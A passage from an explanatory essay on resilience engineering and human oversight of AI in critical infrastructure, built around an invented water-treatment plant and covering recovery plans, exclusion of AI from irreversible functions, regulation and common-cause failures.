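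Most of U, the unlisted part of the expected harm, belongs in the bottom row, so the rule gives a clear reason to prepare for surprises, though a less convincing reason to accept them. Wildavsky thought that people learn safety through trial and error, and that society has become safer despite a stream of new hazards. Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that governments helped make people healthier by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. He adds that Wildavsky totalled benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who bears them. If a supplier learns from a chlorine failure in one town, its other nineteen plants benefit, but the lesson comes too late for the people who fell ill.

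People also have to survive a mistake to learn from it. Wildavsky recognised this in an earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which argues that when the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. His argument therefore supports experimenting with AI for leak detection much more strongly than experimenting with the chlorine dose.

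### Hollnagel's four abilities

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher and one of the founders of resilience engineering, broke resilience down into four abilities. Hollnagel (2010) defines them roughly as follows, with examples from the water plant added:

- *Respond* to regular and irregular conditions effectively and flexibly. The night shift can set the dose by hand, and can also improvise when the procedure doesn't fit.
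- *Monitor* short-term developments and revise the assessment of risk. Somebody plots the outlet chlorine every week and asks why it is falling.
- *Learn* from past events by finding out what really happened and why. The staff investigate a near miss as seriously as an accident.
- *Anticipate* long-term threats and opportunities. A manager notices that farms are replacing the forest upstream, or that the last operator who can dose by hand retires next year.

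Hollnagel describes a resilient organisation as one that can respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. An organisation that lacks any of these abilities is not resilient in his sense, however good it is at the others. For example, a crew that responds well to a failure but doesn't learn from it will be no better prepared for the next one.

Resilience is broader than recovery. The AI framework in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) places reliability engineering before deployment and resilience engineering after it. But under the definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2009), a resilient system also adjusts before a disturbance. That definition seems better for planning, since a utility that waits for an emergency before looking for tankers may find none.

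### Woods on stretching beyond the plan

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, distinguishes two abilities that people often confuse. *Robustness* is the ability to withstand disturbances that engineers have understood and modelled. *Graceful extensibility*, his term, is the ability to adapt to surprises they did not anticipate. A water treatment plant with three cloudiness sensors is robust to the failure of one. If a mudslide buries all three, the plant needs an operator who thinks of lowering a jar into the river to check the water and has time to do it.

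The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness. Woods (2016) explains in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that a brittle system performs well up to the limit of what it can handle and then collapses. He adds that systems are generally more brittle than managers realise, because staff quietly fill the gaps. Managers who don't see this may then cut the resources that allowed staff to do so.

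A small calculation shows how this could happen at the water plant. Suppose two operators work the night shift, which gives them 120 minutes of working time in each hour. Routine work takes 50. If the dosing model fails, they take a chlorine sample every quarter of an hour, at ten minutes a sample, which adds 40:

spare time = 120 − 50 − 40 = 30 minutes in each hour

If the pump-scheduling model fails on the same night, running the pumps by hand adds 45 minutes of work per hour, which leaves the operators 15 minutes short every hour until someone else arrives. Woods calls this *saturation*, the point at which current demands have used up the capacity to respond. If the utility cuts the shift to one operator because the AI does so much of the work, that operator can still handle an ordinary night, when routine work takes 50 minutes per hour. But a failure of the dosing model alone would leave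 the operator 30 minutes short every hour.

Woods describes three ways organisations become brittle. They can run out of capacity when problems arrive faster than they can respond, as the single operator would. Groups can also work at cross-purposes, each doing its own job well but making another's harder. At the utility, the pump crew might refill the tank as fast as possible while the treatment crew needed a slower flow to disinfect the water. Finally, people can stick to an outdated approach despite the evidence, which Woods illustrates with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

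AI is unlikely to adapt to surprises by itself. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI designed for uncertainty that can be modelled statistically handles cascading failures poorly when they go beyond its training assumptions. They therefore want to limit its autonomy in critical infrastructure.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, co-edited a founding book of resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but has since sharply criticised Hollnagel's ideas. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which tries to stop things from going wrong, with "Safety-II", which studies how people make things go right under changing conditions. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson replies that his Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In a 2026 version, she adds that no industry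 has relied mainly on investigating accidents, because the main emphasis has always been on preventing them.

The more important disagreement for AI is over how much a design may depend on people adapting. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) summarises it well. Leveson believes this dependence is itself dangerous, and that engineers who need operators to rescue the system have not controlled the hazards properly. Resilience engineers reply that every design is incomplete, so operators will have to fill the gaps whether or not anyone planned for it. These adaptations usually make the system safer, but investigators tend to notice only those that contributed to an accident.

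The water plant gives some support to both. The outlet analyser has no low-chlorine alarm, and a utility that relied on alert staff instead of adding one would deserve Leveson's criticism. Adaptation can also hide a design fault. If the operators learned to raise the dose every Saturday, they would protect the town from the model's tannery shortcut, but the supplier might never find out about that flaw. But no designer could have prepared the plant for every combination of mudslide, spill and software update. A reasonable compromise is to engineer out the hazards the utility knows about, train people for the rest, and treat every workaround as a fault report.

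Neither school has persuaded the other. Haavik (2021) observes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the core arguments have remained remarkably stable.

### A plan organised by effect

A written plan can work for events that nobody can predict if it is organised by what the AI is doing to the plant, rather than why. An operator on a night shift can't tell whether a low dose comes from new farmland, a bad update or a frozen sensor, and doesn't need to know before switching to something simpler. The plan needs to distinguish only three effects: the AI is unavailable, plausibly wrong or acting harmfully. If staff can't tell which applies, they should assume the worst of those that might.

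The most detailed official advice for equipment of this kind is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. *Operational technology* means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to set thresholds for reverting to systems without AI, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident plans. Unlike NIST's framework, it specifies what should take over from the AI, namely traditional automation or manual control. The guidance is voluntary, and operators choose the thresholds themselves.

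For chlorine dosing, the plan might fit on one page (all entries are invented):

| | AI unavailable | AI plausibly wrong | AI acting harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No new dose for three minutes | Outlet chlorine averages below 0.7 milligrams per litre for half an hour, or below 0.95 for a week | A protection layer acts, or the AI changes a setting it should not be able to reach |
| Who may disengage the AI without permission | Happens automatically | Any operator on duty | Anyone on site |
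| Reduced service | Fixed dose of 3.5 milligrams per litre | The same fixed dose, with a hand sample every hour | Plant closed, town on stored water for up to eight hours, then dosing by hand |
| Version to restore | Current version, from a backup | Previous version, if the update caused the problem | None until the investigation ends, then a clean copy with new passwords |
| Evidence to keep | Error messages and times | A year of inputs, outputs and version numbers; water samples | The same, plus the computer's memory and network records |
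| Conditions for return | One hour of normal output while disconnected | Cause found, then two weeks disconnected | Cause found, access reduced, approval from a manager outside operations |
| Rehearsal | Switch the AI off for one shift a month | False readings in a simulator, without warning | Yearly exercise in which staff isolate the AI and close the plant |

**Triggers.** The plan uses two averages for the second effect because failures develop at different speeds. In the farmland example, chlorine falls by 0.02 milligrams per litre each week. The half-hour average would take more than 15 weeks to fall below 0.7, while the weekly average would fall below 0.95 in the third week. A bad update could cause the same shortage within an hour, and the half-hour average would then reach its trigger first. Chlorine can also vary for harmless reasons, so the utility should check in its past records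 how often each trigger would have gone off needlessly.

**Authority.** An operator should switch the AI off if the expected harm of leaving it on exceeds the cost of switching:

p × h > c

where p is the probability that the model is dangerously wrong, h is the harm it would then do, and c is the cost of an unnecessary switch. If a switch costs $2,000 in chlorine and overtime, and a dangerous dose would do $1 million of harm, the operator should switch whenever p is above 0.2%. Someone who is 99% sure that the model is fine should still turn it off. An operator who has to wake a manager, or expects blame for a false alarm, will probably wait for much stronger evidence. The plan should therefore promise that nobody will suffer for switching too early. This reasoning depends on having a cheap fallback, which many systems don't have.

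Operators also need the technical means to switch off the AI. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and may need an internet connection to function. CISA advises buyers to agree with the vendor on when the AI features can be turned off, and to keep control of the switch themselves. It also asks owners to list every component that relies on the AI. For example, if the software that orders chlorine uses the dosing model's forecast, switching off the model could leave the plant without chlorine a few weeks later.

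**Reduced service.** The fixed dose of 3.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre is deliberately high. It leaves 1 milligram per litre in the water after a storm and 2.5 on an ordinary day, both below the alarm level of 3. Customers would notice the taste, and the extra by-products make the dose unsuitable as a permanent setting. It also uses 35 litres of chlorine solution an hour instead of the usual 20. A full 10,000-litre tank would last 12 days instead of 21, so the plan should include an early delivery. Hourly samples show whether the river has changed so much that even this dose is too low.

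Going back to the last known good version of the model helps only if the update caused the problem. A quick test is to give both versions the same recent sensor readings. If the old version recommends a sensible dose and the new one doesn't, the update is probably to blame. If both recommend the same wrong dose, the river or a sensor has probably changed, and going back would not help. The test requires a working copy of the old version, which the utility may not be able to get if it rents the model as an online service.

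Silent degradation can last for months, so the utility needs records that go back further than that. Storing twenty numbers a minute for a year takes only about 84 megabytes. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of people or other machines. If the AI has acted harmfully, staff should disconnect it from the valves and the network but leave the computer running, because turning it off would erase its memory.

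Two weeks without a bad dose is weak evidence that the AI is safe to reconnect. By the 3/n rule, it shows only that bad doses occur on fewer than about 1 in 5 days. The utility should therefore decide mainly on whether it has found the cause and shown that the repaired model handles the conditions in which it failed. If nobody can find the cause, the utility could reconnect the model with tighter limits on the dose, or do without it.

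Woods reports that some operators of large online services "embrace" small failures, even during important periods, and then review them without assigning blame. They expect the next failure to be different, but the practice builds general skills such as recognising an anomaly and deciding which functions to preserve. A water utility can safely rehearse the loss of its AI by switching it off while it is working. To rehearse the AI giving wrong doses, the utility needs a simulator, because it shouldn't send those doses to a real town. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. Regular drills also slow the loss of manual skills.

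### Evidence from 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, provide some of the few measurements of how such preparations affect recovery. They studied systems that combine components such as a search tool that finds documents, a language model that writes answers from them, and software that coordinates the two. They collected 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorted them into 23 failure modes.

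In one incident, an automated job changed how a company's system indexed its documents but not how it processed questions. The search tool began to return irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days, until a user complained. About half of the 150 incidents involved this kind of silent degradation. On average, people took 4.2 days to detect a silent failure and 12 minutes to detect a crash.

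Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components and introduced one fault for each of the 23 failure modes, running each test 100 times with and without safeguards. One safeguard, a *circuit breaker*, cuts off a component that fails five times in 30 seconds and sends a prepared response instead. It reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Checks on the quality of each component's output caught 73% of silent degradation. With three or more safeguards in place, the average repair time fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4.

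The cut looks large partly because the system without the safeguards had only unstructured monitoring, which Paul and Nandy call a naive baseline. Many companies already program systems to retry failed requests after increasingly long delays, and the experiment did not show how much the safeguards would add to that. It also used only one test system, with no people in the loop and no real customers.

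A deeper limitation is that the faults came from the same list as the safeguards. The experiment shows how well a system recovers from 23 known kinds of failure, which is robustness in Woods's sense, but it provides little evidence about recovery from a new kind. A better test of resilience would design the safeguards using only the incidents from 2024, then cause the kinds of failure that first appeared in 2025. The collection also left out incidents without a documented cause, which are the ones most likely to have baffled the people responding.

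Repair time is also a small part of the problem when a failure is silent. As a rough illustration, the detection times from the real incidents can be added to the repair times from the experiment:

| | Detection | Total with slow repair (28.7 minutes) | Total with fast repair (8.4 minutes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 12 minutes | 41 minutes | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Silent failure | 6,048 minutes | 6,077 minutes | 6,056 minutes | 0.3% |

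For silent failures, the quality checks are therefore much more valuable than faster repairs. The water utility could apply this lesson cheaply by setting a low alarm on its analyser before it spends money on restarting the model faster.

### When many organisations need the same plan

A utility can prepare its own staff, but it also depends on suppliers, neighbours and the power grid. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A dosing model that runs in a distant data centre may go offline in the same regional blackout that stops the pumps, so the emergency plan shouldn't rely on it.

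Pendleton and colleagues also argue that operators have limited time to adopt resilience measures. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect the same pattern with AI, and want operators to act before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. This argument is persuasive for the water plant, because keeping the hand-operated valve costs little today, while putting one back after a renovation might mean closing the plant.

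Companies that develop the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety policies that set out which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or withhold a model. These policies can be criticised for focusing on what happens inside each company and neglecting how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if a model caused serious harm. This criticism is better supported than Mengesha's claim, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that the policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed. That claim is slightly too strong, since Mengesha also acknowledges that the policies provide for monitoring after release.

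If the developer of a general-purpose model discovers a dangerous fault, withdrawing the model overnight may be the right decision, but every utility that uses it will lose it at once. If two neighbouring water utilities both planned to hire the same tankers, only one will get them. Each plan was reasonable by itself, so this is a large-scale version of what Woods calls working at cross-purposes.

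Mengesha proposes a public registry to expose such conflicts in advance. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans. To discourage empty promises, organisations might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites precedents such as the international rules that require countries to report disease outbreaks within set times.

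The registry is only a proposal, and companies have reasons to resist it. Preparing for a crisis costs each of them money, while most of the benefit goes to others, and a public commitment limits what they can decide later. Someone would also have to imagine the scenarios in advance. But if two utilities discovered their tanker problem while discussing a cyberattack, fixing it would help them in other emergencies too.

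### Can anyone tell whether it works?

Resilience is hard to measure because it shows only when something unexpected happens. Hollnagel addresses this with the Resilience Assessment Grid, a set of questions about the four abilities. In *RAG*, his chapter on the method, he accepts that nobody can manage resilience directly and that an organisation may fail to use its abilities when it needs them. Cooper (2020) is much harsher, arguing in *The Emperor has no clothes* that resilience engineering spread on faith, without field studies showing that it works.

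Cooper's criticism is a good reason not to put a number on the benefit of a recovery plan, though one can do so for a pump too small to cause an overdose. It is a weaker reason to have no plan, because parts of a plan are easy to measure. The utility can time how long the night shift takes to reach the fixed dose and calculate how many spare minutes the operators have in each hour. If it holds twelve monthly drills and all succeed, the chance of failure is below about 1 in 4 by the 3/n rule. That result is modest and applies only to the kind of event in the drill. To get closer to a real surprise, the utility could ask someone from another plant to design the exercise and keep it secret.

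A good recovery plan might make people careless about prevention, which is probably a bigger worry than measurement. Suppose (with invented figures) that each dosing failure makes 100 people ill, and a new plan reduces this to 20. If the utility then relaxes, buys a cheaper model and has six failures a year instead of one, 120 people fall ill each year instead of 100. The plan does net harm once failures become more than five times as common. In practice, net harm might begin at a lower failure rate, because operators who have to rescue the plant every few weeks will be tired and have less time for other problems.

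Few supporters of resilience want this trade. Wildavsky warned against overloading the response, and Mengesha writes that planning for failure does not weaken the case for prevention. But the utility may still cut prevention when its budget is tight, so it needs a rule. It could set its standard for the AI as if the recovery plan did not exist, and keep that standard when the plan improves. It could also report every use of the plan to its board as a failure of prevention, even if nobody fell ill.

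## Keeping AI out of functions whose failure could not be undone

Safeguards, drills and recovery plans all depend on an organisation being able to survive a failure and do better next time. Some losses would make that impossible, so the people who worry most about them want to keep AI out of any function that could cause one, however good the safeguards look.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case for giving up some technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island accident. He sorted systems by two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that people have no time to intervene and nothing to substitute.

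In 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems like this one will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures combine faster than anyone can make sense of them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

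Perrow doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. He also thought that nobody could organise the staff well, because surprising interactions require operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control.

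Perrow judged technologies by their complexity and coupling, but also by how many people an accident could kill and what it would cost to do without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict genetic engineering and some shipping, and keep improving chemical plants and aviation, though he considered both complex and tightly coupled.

AI can push a system towards the dangerous end of both scales. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that AI in infrastructure often works inside tightly coupled networks, where a small internal fault can grow into a general outage. CISA lists cascading failure from tighter coupling among the risks of unreliable AI. The water plant's eight hours of stored water keep its coupling loose. An AI that schedules the pumps might save electricity by letting the tank run down to two hours' supply, which would leave staff two hours to solve a dosing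 problem instead of eight.

Perrow gave no way to measure either property, so it is easy to conclude after an accident that the system had both. Airliners have also become far safer since 1984, partly through added safeguards. Some safeguards even make a system simpler. For example, replacing the large chlorine valve with a small pump removes a dangerous interaction without adding a sensor or software. Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust layers of clever monitoring, but a weaker one to distrust a physical limit.

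### When nobody can learn from the failure

A second argument for exclusion doesn't depend on Perrow's theory. Suppose that using AI in some function brings a benefit b each year compared with the best alternative, and that the AI has a yearly probability p of causing a loss L. The AI is worth using only if

p × L < b, or p < b/L

By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that p is this low takes about

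3 × L/b

years of operation without the loss. The larger the loss is compared with the benefit, the longer the record has to be.

Suppose the AI saves the utility $200,000 a year (all these figures are invented). If the worst it can do is burst a main, which would cost $2 million, the ratio of the loss to the yearly saving (L/b) is 10. The utility then needs 30 plant-years of evidence, which its supplier's twenty plants would produce in eighteen months. Suppose the utility also lets the AI control the injection of treated water into the region's only aquifer, for the same yearly saving. Permanent contamination would cost $2 billion, so L/b is 10,000 and the utility needs 30,000 plant-years of evidence, which would take the twenty plants 1,500 years.

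The utility can also learn from a burst main, because engineers can find and fix the fault that caused it. If the model has five hidden faults and each bursts one main before engineers fix the fault, the total cost is $10 million. Finding a fault after it has contaminated the aquifer does not undo the damage to the region.

Waiting, by contrast, is easy to undo, because the utility can connect the AI later if better evidence arrives. Ten years without it would cost $2 million in lost savings, a thousandth of the aquifer's value. The delay is worthwhile if it avoids even a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination.

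Planners could use this reasoning to forbid almost anything by imagining a large enough loss, so they should first have to show how the AI's output could credibly cause that loss. They should also compare the AI with human operators, who don't have a 30,000-year safety record with aquifers either. If people are about as likely to ruin an aquifer, keeping the AI out does not make it safer. The argument is strongest where the AI adds a new way for the loss to happen and the older method has a long record of failing in ways that engineers understand.

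### Where regulators draw the line now

CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. The warning about language models would not rule out the water plant's dosing model, which only produces a number.

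Aviation regulators have set a more precise limit. Engineers assign aircraft software a level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A (could destroy the aircraft) through D (minor harm) to E (no harm). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in a March 2024 concept paper that it would initially accept no learned components at level A or B. It explained that experience in service was limited and that some methods for showing that such components meet the strictest requirements did not yet exist. It promised to revisit the limit as experience grew.

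One practical problem is that a standard check on software testing is of little use for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test can score 100%. They report that the American regulator, the FAA, is also starting with less critical functions. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, a function rated level D. The committee writing a joint international standard planned to cover only the less critical levels, C and D, in the first edition because it had reached no agreement on A or B. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the bodies behind the standard, also exclude models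 that keep learning in service.

EASA is already exploring what might come after its current limit. Its latest draft guidance, opened for comment in June (EASA, 2026), deals with AI that operates while the responsible person is far away or absent. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would also let an AI qualify at one level lower if it demonstrably made flying safer overall, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Some pilots want stricter limits. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings.

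Nuclear regulators have been less definite. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles on AI, which they state are neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). NEI Magazine's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the principles deal with managing AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU*, a paper promoting their company's system, that the US regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, but that its proposed rule for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation.

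Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British regulator, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, because engineers cannot fully specify or test its behaviour except in the simplest applications. But British nuclear operators have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and Adelard considers using an AI justified if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable.

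After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". "Involved" is vague enough to describe an officer who approves each strike or one who approved the software a year earlier. Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but clearer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear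 weapons.

### Four degrees of human oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen offer a graded alternative to simply allowing or excluding AI. They describe four modes of oversight and match them to tasks by how severe an error would be and how fast someone has to act, among other things. The last column here adds invented examples from the water utility:

| Mode | What people do | Where it fits | At the water utility |
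|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation; designers set limits and fallbacks beforehand | Routine operation, and tasks too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds | Adjusting the dose within the range of the small pumps |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation and predicting maintenance | Scheduling the pumps |
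| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service, and other decisions where an error could do major harm | Reopening the plant after an overdose |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules within which the AI works | Crises and disaster recovery | Deciding which districts lose water first in a drought |

An organisation can use several modes at once and switch between them. A pump-scheduling AI might run under supervision on ordinary days but need approval for every change during a flood. This is more practical than one rule for the whole plant, and it fits European law. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the EU's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation of infrastructure, but it requires designers to make human oversight possible.

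The severity of a failure can be a reason to require human approval even when its speed makes approval impossible. A cascading blackout, for example, could do enormous harm but spreads too fast for anyone to approve a response. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation in such cases if the design and its safeguards ensure safety. Perrow would have been most suspicious of these systems because they are the most tightly coupled.

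Part of the conflict disappears once planners distinguish AI from other automation. A conventional relay can disconnect a power line in a fraction of a second by following a fixed rule that engineers have checked, so keeping AI out of a fast, dangerous function doesn't have to mean giving the job to a person. The hard cases arise when no simple rule works well and people are too slow. Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme, based on law, standards and crisis research rather than trials, gives little help with those cases.

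### Lives that exclusion could cost

Keeping AI out of a function can also harm people, if the AI would have done the job better than they do. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and normally only the scans with the highest scores went to a second radiologist.

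Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The percentages leave some doubt about how many women benefited. For every 100 cancers that came to light between screenings in the ordinary group, radiologists had found about 282 at screening. The corresponding figures in the AI group were about 88 between screenings and 363 at screening. Screening with AI found about 81 more cancers, but only about 12 fewer came to light before the next screening. Many of the other 69 would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Because the trial measured cancers, not deaths, it is good evidence of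 earlier detection but only suggestive evidence of lives saved.

Even so, a hospital that banned the AI would probably delay some women's diagnoses, and nobody could identify which women were affected. Waymo's record of fewer serious crashes than human drivers is another reason to be cautious about bans. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) also accepts that some AI allows safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

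But this kind of evidence exists only for functions in which each failure does limited harm. Researchers could compare two ways of reading mammograms because an error harms one woman at a time and the screening programme can be corrected. They could not run a comparable trial on 106,000 nuclear alerts. The Swedish results are therefore a strong objection to excluding AI from medicine in general, but they provide very little evidence about functions where a single error could cause a catastrophe that could not be undone.

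### Exclude or protect?

A useful test for keeping AI out of a function has to allow AI that reads mammograms but exclude AI that could launch nuclear missiles. Irreversible harm to a person is too broad a criterion, because a missed cancer can be fatal and mammography AI would be excluded too. A better test is whether a single failure could cause a loss so large and permanent that correcting the system afterwards would be pointless.

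Planners could exclude AI from a function when they can trace a credible route from its output to such a loss and nothing independent of the AI can block that route. They should make an exception if leaving the AI out would make the same loss at least as likely. For several functions, the test might come out like this:

| Function | Could one failure cause a loss beyond correction? | Can something independent block it? | Result |
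|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | No | A radiologist reads every scan | Protect |
| Dosing chlorine through the small pumps | Yes, if many people died | For an overdose, yes: the pump is too small | Protect, with a separate safeguard against underdosing |
| Deciding when the chlorine trip should act | Yes, for the same reason | Not if the trip is the last safeguard | Exclude, and use a fixed rule |
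| Injecting water into the only aquifer | Yes | Yes, if a laboratory has to pass each batch first | Protect if the check is compulsory, otherwise exclude |
| Launching nuclear missiles | Yes | No, because nobody can recall them | Exclude |

The third row is consistent with Adelard's finding on reliability. If the trip is the last safeguard, and conventional software or a mechanical switch can do its job, using a less reliable AI adds risk for no benefit. People can still disagree about how to apply the test, especially about which routes are credible, and the test will not catch a route that nobody has imagined.

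An organisation can exclude AI from a decision on paper and still let it decide in practice. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to respond to a warning of a missile attack, and the only analysis comes from an AI that rates the attack as certainly real. The officer formally makes the decision but has nothing to weigh against the AI's answer. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they may be unable to spot. The Swedish AI gave only advice on each scan, but its score also determined whether a second radiologist looked at the scan.

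EASA has a sensible rule for software tools that could be applied more widely. A tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool must meet a standard that matches the risk. Under this rule, planners should assume that people will always follow an AI adviser, unless they can show otherwise.

The water utility could test its operators in a simulator by mixing a hundred unsafe doses into the AI's recommendations. If the operators rejected only five, the AI would in effect be setting the dose, and the utility should limit the AI as strictly as if it were connected directly to the valve.

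## Whether the backup fails along with the AI

An operator who approves whatever the AI recommends will be wrong whenever the AI is wrong. Backup equipment can have the same weakness. The earlier calculation for the chlorine valve gave each protection layer a 1 in 100 chance of failing, then multiplied to get a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

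The second factor equals 1 in 100 only if the failures are independent, meaning that losing one layer doesn't make losing the other more likely. If a flood fills the room that houses both devices, the second factor is close to 1 and the second layer adds almost no protection. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail at once from a shared cause.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have used a simple model of this problem since the 1970s. They assume that a fraction β (beta) of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts together, while the rest are independent. For two layers that each fail with probability p,

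P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 in 10,000. The expected number of chlorine overdoses per year rises from about 9 to about 95 in a million.

One small oversight can produce a β of 10%. Staff have to bypass both layers when they disinfect the plant after repairs, because either one would cut off the strong dose. If they forget to restore the layers, and the plant supplies the town in that condition for nine hours a year, both are missing for 0.001 of the time, which equals the whole shared term in the formula.

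Adding a third layer helps much less than one might expect. The table gives the number of times that every layer fails, per 10,000 dangerous commands:

| β | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |

The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only two of the three layers. But it shows why finding one shared cause can be more useful than adding another safeguard.

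A layer can also share a cause with the AI itself. Suppose the utility gave the dosing model the outlet chlorine reading as an extra input. An analyser stuck at a low value would make the model raise the dose and would also hide the excess from the trip. If a tenth of the dangerous commands arose this way, only the mechanical switch would protect the town from them:

0.088 × (0.1 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000096 per year

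The risk is again about ten times higher, even though the two layers are independent of each other.

### One flood and one update

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 emergency diesel generators for six reactors. If their failures had been independent, the chance of losing nearly all of them at once would have been close to zero. The tsunami left only one able to supply power. Most of the generators were in basements near the sea and depended on seawater for cooling. Two others were air-cooled and stayed dry in a separate building, but the water flooded the switchboards that carried their power. The one that could still supply power was also air-cooled, and it kept reactors 5 and 6 supplied because it stood on higher ground and its switchboard still worked. A different kind of generator was therefore not enough, because the equipment that delivered its power had to survive too. For the same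 reason, the portable FLEX equipment at American plants needs protection from the disaster it is meant for.

Software can spread a shared cause much further. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file as an update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. A hospital's or airline's spare computers were no help if they were switched on and running the same software.

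Some customers had set the program to stay one version behind as a precaution. The setting did not cover the program's configuration files, so they received the faulty file anyway. A utility that delays new versions of its dosing model should check whether the delay also covers settings and data feeds.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Programs can fail together even when nothing connects them. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write their own versions of a program, and a computer takes the majority answer. The method promises great reliability if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) and found that the versions in their experiment failed together more often than independence would predict.

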